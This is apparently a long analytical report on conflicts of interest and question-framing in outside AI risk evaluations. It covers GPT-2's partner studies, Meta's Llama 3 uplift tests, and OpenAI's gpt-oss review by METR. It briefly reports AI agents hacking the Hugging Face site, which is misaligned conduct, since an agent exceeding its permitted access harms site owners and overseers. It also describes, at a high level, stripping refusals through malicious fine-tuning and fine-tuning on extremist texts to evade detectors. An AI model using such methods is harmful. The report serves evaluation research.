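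SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It promises to disclose in every public report whether it was paid, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results. Its funding rule is less strict than METR's, but both organisations tell readers what they need to know to judge how much to discount the findings because of who paid.

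Accenture may have a conflict of interest in evaluating Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would place evaluators inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, which NPR describes as the field's first such partnership. Accenture already had a separate agreement with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. When NPR asked about the possible conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that do not mention it.

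A consulting firm that helps to sell a product has a stake in the product's reputation, whatever its evaluators are paid. Accounting firms have faced the same conflict. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud. American law has since restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but no such rule covers AI evaluators. Nothing published suggests that Accenture has softened a finding, and its evaluators had barely started work when NPR's article appeared. The firm could still have helped its case by explaining how it keeps its evaluations separate from its sales work.

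An earlier dispute shows that a funder can gain things other than a favourable result, such as access to the test and limits on what the evaluator discloses. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 critics pointed out that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said that its contract had limited what it could disclose, and that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch held back a separate set of problems as a check.

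FrontierMath measures ability, not risk, and a high score was good publicity, so OpenAI's incentive was the opposite of a developer's incentive in a safety test. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But its funding got it early access to the test and a period when its role as funder was not disclosed. Readers who learned of the score before they learned of the funding couldn't have taken either into account.

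### Why dependence on access matters most

People often lump all of these ties together as "conflicts of interest", but they differ in how much they reward a favourable finding and in how easily a rule can remove them:

- **A fixed fee** pays the evaluator the same whatever it finds. SecureBio's recovery of its costs is an example.
- **A fee that depends on the findings** rewards a particular answer directly.
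- **Dependence on future access or work** rewards an evaluator for staying on good terms with the developer.
- **Equity** gives an evaluator, or its staff, a share in the developer's success. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company to become assessors often cannot sell their shares for some time.
- **Personal ties** include friendships, shared offices and the hope of a job at the company later.

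Of these, a fee that depends on the findings does the most damage in any single study. It is also the easiest to ban, because it requires an agreement, written or not. SecureBio and OpenAI both say they rule it out. Equity can be large, but a rule can deal with it too, by requiring the holder to sell it, disclose it or stay off the project.

A fixed fee affects an evaluator's findings least. The Gujarat auditors reported far more honestly under new terms that paid them nearly twice the usual price. Under those terms, the factory could also no longer pick them, drop them or reward them for leniency. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, but it shows that well-paid auditors can be more truthful than badly paid ones.

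Dependence on future access does the most to undermine AI risk studies as a whole, because it affects paid and unpaid evaluators alike and none of them can opt out of it. An evaluator that loses a client's fee might replace it with a grant, but only OpenAI can let anyone test an unreleased OpenAI model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), an account of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the Hugging Face site, rests on six days that two METR staff and a contractor spent on OpenAI's premises, access that no donor could have bought. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the developer controls the terms whether it pays the evaluator or merely invites it.

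An evaluator that depends on the company in this way can also soften a sentence or drop a marginal finding without being asked, because it knows the company will choose testers again for the next model. There is some evidence from finance that the amount of future business at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

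Developers also depend on evaluators, which weakens this argument. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its results needs evaluators with a good reputation, and people would notice if METR stopped working with it. There are only a few well-known evaluators, and each has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulators. METR's account of the hack was also unflattering to OpenAI, although the incident was already public and OpenAI had invited the investigators in. Stronger evidence of independence would be an evaluator that reported, before a release, a serious danger the developer had not disclosed, and was invited back for the next model.

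Personal ties are the hardest to judge. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others, who think auditors cannot psychologically stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives changed a lot in Gujarat, which suggests that this involvement is not the only cause of bias. But the experiment also randomly assigned auditors to factories they hadn't chosen and might not have known, so it may have cut personal ties along with financial ones. In AI, staff share offices and move between companies and evaluators, so an assigned evaluator might still be a friend of someone at the developer.

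### The shortage of people without ties

A developer could fairly answer that an evaluator with no ties to the industry would probably be a bad one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Philanthropy pays for some of the work, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and insufficient. If evaluators refused all company money, there would be fewer studies, and some of the remaining ones would be worse.

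This is a good defence of paying evaluators and of hiring people who used to work at AI companies, but a much weaker defence of letting the developer choose them. Gujarat used the certified audit firms already in the market and changed who assigned, paid and checked them, without having to find new auditors with no connection to industry. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly say there is a case for AI companies bearing most of the cost of evaluations, because they stand to gain most from advanced models, but that having the companies also perform the evaluations creates a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie want the companies to pay into a common fund that would choose the assessors.

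Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can also evaluate models. They would still need access to a model before its release, so they would depend on the developer's goodwill as METR does, though losing it would do less harm to a university researcher with a salary and other projects.

### What nobody seems to have compared

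No AI study seems to have made a comparison like Oostrom's, between evaluators with different funders who tested the same model for the same danger. The drug figures give a reason to expect some bias, and the Gujarat figures suggest that the terms evaluators work under could matter more than their characters, but neither shows how large the effect is in AI risk studies. It could be small among evaluators who publish their methods and disclose their ties, but it could also be larger than in medicine, where a trial usually has a fixed procedure and regulators look at the data.

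A difference between funded and unfunded AI studies wouldn't by itself show which group was wrong, and the drug comparisons have the same weakness. *SPIRIT 2025* notes that trials without industry money are also susceptible to bias and that funders differ in their agendas. Many donors to AI safety organisations give because they think the technology is dangerous, so an evaluator that relies on them may have a reason to prefer an alarming result. The Gujarat evidence is stronger because the researchers could check the auditors' reports against repeat readings and see that the auditors on the old terms were wrong.

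Open weights make a similar check possible for AI, because a separately funded team could repeat the developer's study on the same model and then try again with better tools. If the team followed the original procedure and got a very different answer, the funder's influence on the conduct or reporting of the study would be one possible explanation, along with error and chance. If the answer changed only with better tools, the problem would be weak elicitation in the original study. Repeating the developer's tests would not reveal a badly chosen question, because the second team would be asking the same one.

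## Who chooses the question: the GPT-2 partner studies and later cases

In 2019 OpenAI invited four outside research groups to study its language model GPT-2 while it was deciding whether to release the full version. It published two of the resulting studies and summarised the terms on which it had shared the model, so readers can compare what OpenAI asked with what it concluded.

### Four sizes in nine months

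GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest model, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger models tended to write more reliably coherent text. The pause before each larger release let OpenAI study the risks and use what it learned from the smaller models to decide about the next one.

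In August, OpenAI named its four partners and what each was studying:

- Cornell University looked at how easily disinformation written by a language model takes people in.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists could misuse GPT-2 online.
- The University of Oregon was developing prompts that would reveal the model's biases.
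- The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on specialised text.

None of the four studies was about email impersonation, although OpenAI had named it as a worry in February. OpenAI monitored public forums itself and found people discussing spam and phishing, but no sign that they were writing code for either. When it released the full model in November, its report included studies from Cornell and Middlebury, but the work at Oregon and Texas was still going on.

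### What Cornell measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the credibility survey. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, each continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed adverts and other stray text, and nobody picked out the better stories. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility index from 1 to 10.

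| Model | OpenAI published it | Mean credibility | Rise over the previous size | Rise over 355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | February 2019 | not surveyed | | |
| 355M | May 2019 | 6.07 | | |
| 774M | August 2019 | 6.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | November 2019 | 6.91 | 0.19 | 0.84 |

In its November announcement, OpenAI put these scores under the heading "Humans find GPT‑2 outputs convincing". The company said the scores made it "more inclined to release" the largest model because the increase over the 774M model seemed small.

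The rise of 0.19 was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected that it would be with more respondents. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 with 200 people per model. The true rise could then have been anything from slightly below zero to nearly 0.6, which is almost as large as the step before it. Kreps and McCain also ran the surveys for each model one after another, so news about North Korea between surveys could have shifted the scores a little.

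An average score also better reflects the threat from a spammer who posts everything the model writes than from a propagandist who generates 25 stories and posts the best one. The propagandist cares about the highest scores, where the 1.5B model had pulled ahead. It got a perfect score from 19 readers, against 14 for the 774M model.

### Judging each step against the one before

OpenAI's comparison with the 774M model was reasonable in November. Anyone could already download that model, so withholding the 1.5B model could prevent only the additional harm from the larger one. But the 774M model was available because OpenAI had published it three months earlier. The relevant figure for what the whole programme had added since May is 0.84.

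If OpenAI had promised in February to stop at any release that raised credibility by more than 0.7, releasing the 774M model and then the 1.5B model would have passed at both steps. Publishing the 1.5B model straight after the 355M model would have failed, even though the readers, the stories and the final outcome would have been the same. Staged release is meant to make a developer more careful, but here it makes the last step look smaller.

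The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this gradual build-up of risk the "boiling frog" problem and recommends deciding how much total risk is tolerable before comparing one release with the last. OpenAI could have used Cornell's data to report both the rise since August and the rise since a fixed date.

Other companies' releases have the same effect. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and a team that included a Brown University researcher later published a model similar in size to the largest version of GPT-2. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, and its release then becomes part of the baseline for the next developer.

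Earlier, in August, OpenAI had compared GPT-2 with real journalism. It reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2 articles credible, while 83% judged real *New York Times* articles credible. A person had picked some of the samples in that study to imitate a real disinformation campaign. OpenAI said then that the research on synthetic text made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. It became more inclined to release when the comparison was with the previous GPT-2, but it published a model both times.

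### The adverse finding

For the Middlebury study, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie collected manifestos, speeches, magazines and political books from four extremist ideologies (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. They generated about 50 texts from each copy with the same opening phrase, and used word counts and clustering software to check whether the texts matched the ideology of their sources.

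The fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 quickly picked up the vocabulary and arguments of their training texts, with occasional lapses, such as when a white supremacist copy briefly attacked Christianity. Fine-tuning also made the output much harder to detect as machine-written, and Grover, a detector built by other researchers, missed most of it. But Grover almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

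OpenAI printed the whole study in its report, listed the result second among its findings in the November announcement, and released the model. It deserves credit for publishing a result it had good reason to dislike. But the study had little chance of changing the decision, which depended on what the last version added to those already public. The study did not compare model sizes, and if extremists could fine-tune GPT-2, they could presumably fine-tune the public versions too.

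In August OpenAI said that it planned to release the largest model in a few months but that "findings from a partner, or malicious usage of our 774M model, could change this". It didn't say which findings would stop the release. It had already released one model after results that made it more cautious, and it went on to release another after a demonstration of misuse. A higher credibility score might have delayed the last release, but Solaiman and colleagues could answer most findings about the model's ability by saying that motivated people could replicate it anyway. Evidence that someone was actually misusing the 774M model seems most likely to have stopped the release, but Solaiman and colleagues accepted that they could not rule out misuse by the most skilled groups, such as state agencies, because such groups are hard to observe.

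OpenAI also gave a reason for going ahead that was unrelated to the partners' results. Although other developers had released larger language models since August, it kept to its original plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The decision may well have been right, since OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse and people were using GPT-2 for writing aids and code completion. But the partner studies are better evidence of what GPT-2 could do than of whether their results could have prevented its release.

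### The terms OpenAI set

Partners received GPT-2 under a legal agreement, through a secure interface for generating text, or both. Solaiman and colleagues summarise the agreement in an appendix. Its main terms were:

- **Approved uses.** The partner could use the model only for purposes listed in an exhibit written for that partner. It could not pass the model to anyone else, use it commercially, or publish derivative works without permission.
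- **Reporting.** The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and deliver a written report at the end.
- **Publication.** The partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It could not publish without OpenAI's prior written approval, "which may only be withheld on safety grounds".
- **Liability and termination.** OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited" and the partner's was unlimited. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

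Under the publication clause, OpenAI could not refuse approval because a result was embarrassing or bad for business. However, there is no definition of "safety grounds" in the summary, and no one but OpenAI is named to decide what they are. OpenAI did publish a paper showing how to turn a model into a propaganda writer, which would be an obvious candidate for refusal. This is some evidence that it applied the clause fairly, though readers can't tell whether it refused to approve other papers. OpenAI has kept a right to approve publications in its more recent contracts with outside testers.

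The approved-uses clause has more effect on which questions partners could study. A partner that noticed something worrying outside its listed purposes would have needed OpenAI's agreement to pursue it, and through updates every four weeks OpenAI would have learned early where a study was heading. The exhibits could have been broad, but the summary does not include them. OpenAI also says it negotiated these agreements extensively, so some questions may have been dropped before anyone signed.

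Two other arrangements gave OpenAI influence that the contract doesn't mention. OpenAI generated the stories for Cornell, so it decided how to sample text from the model. Solaiman and colleagues thought, based on Cornell's earlier work, that improved sampling methods could make GPT-2 better at producing credible text. Kreps, McCain and the three Middlebury researchers also co-wrote the OpenAI report that explains the release. Co-authorship is a normal way to credit people, but it makes their work harder to treat as an outside check on that report's conclusions.

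### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

OpenAI's reasoning in November 2019 was an early use of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, later developed the idea into a method for judging open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how much of that risk exists without open models.
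3. Work out what defences already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models, and that earlier studies disagreed partly because they examined different steps under different assumptions. Cornell's survey, for example, addresses the fourth step for a single threat. Someone could accept all its figures and still think the release dangerous because platforms had no good defence.

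*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) compares, in a table, several biology studies that tested whether language models give people "uplift", meaning extra ability to cause harm. Soice and others gave chatbots to a group of 9 to 12 undergraduates, with no internet-only comparison group, and reported potential for uplift. Mouton and others studied 45 people, compared chatbot users with people who had only the internet, and found no statistically significant uplift. All the listed studies with an internet comparison reported non-significant increases.

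The internet comparison is clearly the better design, since an attacker can use a search engine whatever the developer does. But the results show how much the developer's choice of baseline affects the measured uplift. In 2026 a developer could add existing AI models to the baseline, and the uplift would probably shrink again, as it did in the hospital example.

### Meta's studies of Llama 3

Meta ran two uplift studies before publishing its Llama 3 models in July 2024. Those models are now well behind the best current models, but Meta described the studies in enough detail to show how a developer frames a study's question.

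The first study, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), was about hacking. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half from other technical backgrounds. Each had an hour to attack a practice system with the internet but no language model, then an hour to attack a different system of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B, the largest version. With the model, the less experienced group completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

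They also acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects. A model that gave novices moderate help would probably have produced the same "no significant uplift" result as a model that gave none, so the result is weak evidence against moderate help. The order of the stages could also have biased the result in either direction. Volunteers always used the model second, after an hour's practice, but some had less time for that stage because the session overran into their meetings.

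*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the second study, which was about chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two, some with no formal training and others with some scientific or operational experience, had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack. One group of teams used only the internet, while the other also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a preloaded library of hundreds of scientific papers. Experts then scored the plans. Meta found no significant uplift and assessed the risk from release as low.

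Giving the model tools and a library was a serious attempt to bring out its ability. Meta also says it ran a preliminary study to make sure the sample was large enough. But its paper gives neither the number of teams nor their scores, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study would have missed.

| Choice | Cornell's GPT-2 survey | Meta's hacking study | Meta's weapons study |
|---|---|---|---|
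| Baseline | Smaller versions of GPT-2 | The internet without Llama 3 | The internet without Llama 3 |
| Attacker | Someone who posts unselected output | Meta employees, novice and expert | Pairs with little or moderate skill |
| Setting | One news topic, paid online readers | Practice systems on a simulation service | Written plans |
| Time | One story per reader | One hour per challenge | Six hours |
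| Left out | Fine-tuned models | Models with attack tools attached | Laboratory work |

Each choice in the table has a practical reason. Nobody should let volunteers make a real pathogen, and few employees can spend a month on a hacking exercise. Some of the restrictions even exaggerate the danger, because making a weapon takes more than a good written plan. The time limits more likely understate it, since a determined attacker has weeks to learn how to use a model. Testing one model at a time can understate it too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that studies before release typically do this, whereas its own novices could use several models over longer periods, as a real attacker could.

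The baseline also changed between Meta's other tests of Llama 3. In a simulation of phishing (tricking people into opening harmful files or giving up secrets), Wan and colleagues compared it with competing language models and concluded that it was unlikely to pose a greater risk than those already available. On small exercises in exploiting software flaws, Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, by about 22%. Here they emphasised that the result was no breakthrough and that no AI system had outperformed conventional tools on real software. Both statements may be correct, and they reported the 22% openly. But a developer that can switch the baseline from other models to conventional tools has two ways to reach a reassuring conclusion.

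### A small model first, again

Meta has begun a release that resembles GPT-2's. Shah (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models*, reports that in August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on one consumer graphics card. Meta made it by compressing a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, and says it plans to publish the larger model's main weights eventually.

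Shah doesn't report how Meta will judge the risk of that second step. If Meta measures what Muse Spark adds to Muse Glimmer, it will get a smaller number than if it measures what both models together add to those available before August. A study of Muse Glimmer alone would also be poor evidence about a model that Meta had to shrink to fit on a graphics card.

A baseline can also remove a whole category of harm from the question. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control (an AI system escaping human direction) and systemic risks out of their framework for open-weight models. They say there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these risks worse than proprietary release does, and they promise to add them if such evidence appears. This judgement of marginal risk uses a closed model as the baseline, which makes sense for a developer choosing between two ways of releasing the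 same model but is less helpful to one deciding whether to release it at all. A lack of evidence is also a weaker reason for leaving out a harm when few people have looked for any.

### The case for letting the developer choose

Developers have a good argument for setting the question because they know the model best. Before release, only OpenAI could compare all four sizes of GPT-2, and it identified fake news and impersonation as dangers before any partner had started work. Meta could use a version of Llama 3 without safety training in its phishing simulation, so the test measured what the model could do rather than how often it refused. An outsider with access only to the finished product might have asked about outdated dangers or mistaken the model's refusal for inability.

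A developer sometimes asks questions whose answers it is unlikely to welcome. OpenAI, for example, invited a terrorism research centre to study how extremists could misuse GPT-2. It later gave the outside reviewers of gpt-oss the narrower job of commenting on the company's method.

A developer who knows where a model is dangerous also knows where it is safe, and can choose a baseline that makes the model look safe. Outsiders see only the question the developer chose. The developer's knowledge is a strong reason to consult it about the question and have it supply the right version of the model, but a weaker reason to let it make the final choice alone. This is especially true of the baseline, which requires no private knowledge to choose. Anyone could have suggested comparing GPT-2 with a real newspaper article, and Cornell had done so in its earlier work.

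How much a narrow question limits readers depends on what the researchers publish. Kreps and McCain reported the scores for all three models, so readers can subtract 6.07 from 6.91 and judge the release by that larger difference. But their survey didn't include a real article, so readers can't tell how close the 1.5B model had come to real journalism. Showing one to another 200 respondents would have been enough to find out.

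## An outside review before open weights: the gpt-oss case

In August 2025, nearly six years after the last GPT-2 release, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had done the main risk study itself and asked outsiders to criticise its method. One of them, METR, then published its own account, so readers can compare OpenAI's description of what it did with METR's description of what it asked for.

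### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of open-weight models had been reporting how often their models refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. The researchers, who all worked at OpenAI, removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good equipment and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best training methods and kept the retrained models private.

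On written questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. A study of the released model alone would have been as misleading as the three-day test in the hospital example.

Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by a single point, and lost on the rest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the model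 did not reach High in biology or in hacking.

The hacking results were less worrying. On professional-level puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system, the retrained model scored 3 points below o3, and the extra training had made little difference. No model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a network without help. When every model scores zero, the test can't show how close each came to succeeding, but Wallace and colleagues reasonably treat failure as a strong sign that a model lacks necessary skills. They blame most of the failures on general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Better software around the model might fix some of these weaknesses, and OpenAI accepts that its scores are probably lower bounds on what the model can do.

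Wallace and colleagues originally ended the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by saying that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the version later accepted by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ends instead with their belief that the net new harm from the release is limited. The original wording is more useful for judging the study's role because it connects the results to a decision. Wallace and colleagues did not name a result that would have stopped the release.

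### How close the model came to High

The finding that gpt-oss was below High depended on a few biology tests. The table compares the retrained model's scores with the expert scores OpenAI used.

| What the test covers | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
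| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) or 80% (consensus) | Above 63%, below 80% |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) or 54% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

OpenAI describes the 54% for ProtocolQA inconsistently, calling it the experts' consensus score in the model card and the 80th percentile in the research paper. About four in five experts score no higher than the 80th percentile.

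METR noticed that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and had fallen short only on ProtocolQA. That made ProtocolQA especially important to whether OpenAI would class a model as High. The retrained gpt-oss was in much the same position. It beat most experts on three of the five tests, so it would have been classed as High if the threshold were beating most experts on most of the tests.

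OpenAI had a defensible reason to give more weight to the laboratory procedures. Anyone trying to make a weapon will have experiments go wrong, and a model that can find the mistake is more useful to them than one that merely knows a lot. But Wallace and colleagues also say that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter, and that some scores have margins of error several points wide. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, which it launched in July 2025, less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology. The High threshold therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, so inferring that gpt-oss was below High because it was below o3 leaves little room for error.

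One of the two tests on which the model trailed the experts, TroubleshootingBench, was new. OpenAI built it from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and could not find online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Twelve people with relevant doctorates supplied the expert score. The 80th percentile of twelve results is roughly the third-best, and a different twelve people could easily have moved it by several points.

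### Comparison with other open models

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, asking whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. At first it mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and it added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after other companies released them partway through the work. It then found that on most of the tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

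SecureBio had finished its tests for OpenAI before the two newer models appeared. On its four question sets, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, and about the same as o3. The marginal risk therefore looked lower by the end of the study because competitors had published stronger models, much as OpenAI's own 774M model had made the added risk of the last GPT-2 release look smaller. OpenAI was right to update the comparison, but readers should know that a release a few weeks earlier would have looked somewhat riskier.

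On TroubleshootingBench, both the released and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models. This was one of the two tests where experts were still ahead, so this result fits least well with the claim of minimal marginal risk.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This bias worked against OpenAI's interest, because a fairer comparison would have made gpt-oss stand out less. They also recommend judging absolute risk, because small increases can add up over a series of releases. There is fairly good evidence that gpt-oss was little worse than what people could already download, but the evidence that a model of that strength was safe to publish is weaker, because it depends on where the threshold for High capability is set.

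### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

The Preparedness Framework's third category is self-improvement, OpenAI's term for the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High in this category if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning for this category. They say gpt-oss wasn't close to the threshold and had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks, so a little more training was unlikely to help much.

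OpenAI ran its usual self-improvement tests on the released model and on a version that doesn't refuse. In one test, models had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, and the gpt-oss models scored only two points below o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that o4-mini and o3, another closed model, still scored higher on every self-improvement test.

The reasoning is plausible, and the hacking results support it, because extra training added little to a model that already had general practice in using tools. But OpenAI did not run the experiment that would test it. METR specialises in AI agents and might have been the best outside organisation to question this reasoning, but its review covered only the two categories in which OpenAI had retrained the model.

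### What OpenAI asked METR to review

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI initially sent it and the other reviewers an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft's results and the transcripts came from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers then met with the researchers for what OpenAI describes as a one-hour question session. METR does not mention any access to gpt-oss itself.

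METR reviewed a method and a trial run on a different model. OpenAI then took METR's comments into account when running the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. This order gave METR a chance to influence the design, which reviewers of a finished study don't have. But it also meant that METR, like anyone else, could check the gpt-oss results only by reading the published paper.

OpenAI's guidelines set three conditions for a recommendation to be in scope:

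- It had to be about bringing out more of the model's dangerous abilities or about adding evaluations.
- It had to be relevant to catastrophic risk.
- OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain.

An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions about safeguards. METR says it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge the merits of releasing the weights. OpenAI also hadn't asked it to consider attackers with more resources than those in the research paper. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result, which others could build on. This route doesn't require a malicious expert with a large budget, and it exists only because the weights are open.

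The 14-day limit ruled out some of the most informative evidence. OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps novices, but its tests compare the model's answers with those of experts. The direct test would be an uplift study like Meta's, but with novices doing real laboratory work. Nobody could recruit the volunteers and run that trial in under three weeks. OpenAI could have started one months earlier, but by the time METR was reviewing the method, it was too late to ask for one.

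OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had engaged the outside experts "to independently review and validate" its method, but "validate" overstates their role, which was to make suggestions on a draft. METR says that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's most urgent points. That endorses how OpenAI responded to the review, but not its conclusion that gpt-oss was below High.

### Eight recommendations adopted, or nine

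METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out eight of the 17.

| Kind of recommendation | All: carried out / made | Urgent: carried out / made |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out more of the model's ability | 5 / 7 | 4 / 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 2 / 6 | 1 / 1 |
| Safeguards | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Other information | 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 |
| Total | 8 / 17 | 5 / 6 |

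Two of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. METR asked for extra checks on the test, and OpenAI fixed an earlier version that had overstated the models' scores, then reran every model. METR also wanted the biology training to include material more like that test, and OpenAI added some. In the other four, METR asked OpenAI to show how scores change when a model gets more computing time per question, state the attacker's resources, separate refusals from real inability, and give clear criteria for High.

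METR writes that, according to the model card, OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. But the card has no separate count for METR. OpenAI reports in the card that all the outside reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers called urgent.

The gap between eight and nine probably comes from the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR counts as only partly addressed. Neither organisation confirms this. METR may instead have confused its own total with the nine urgent recommendations that OpenAI adopted from all the reviewers.

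The totals are also hard to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five. But if 12 were urgent and METR marked only six of its own as urgent, the others must have made six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions or used different urgency labels from METR's. The mismatch doesn't look like bad faith, but it means "11 of 22" is not a precise measure of how well OpenAI listened.

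OpenAI adopted five of seven suggestions for getting stronger performance out of the model, but only two of six for additional tests. The deadline may explain the difference, because it is quicker to improve a test than to build one. METR describes only its urgent recommendations individually, so the public doesn't know which four tests OpenAI skipped.

### The recommendations OpenAI declined

OpenAI explains in the model card why it turned down three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. It does not say who made them, and none of the three is among METR's six urgent recommendations.

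One suggestion was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of this and expected little gain from rerunning everything. Its published results support that expectation. In one biology test, taking the model's most common answer from many attempts brought no improvement, and a similar technique in the hacking tests produced only small gains.

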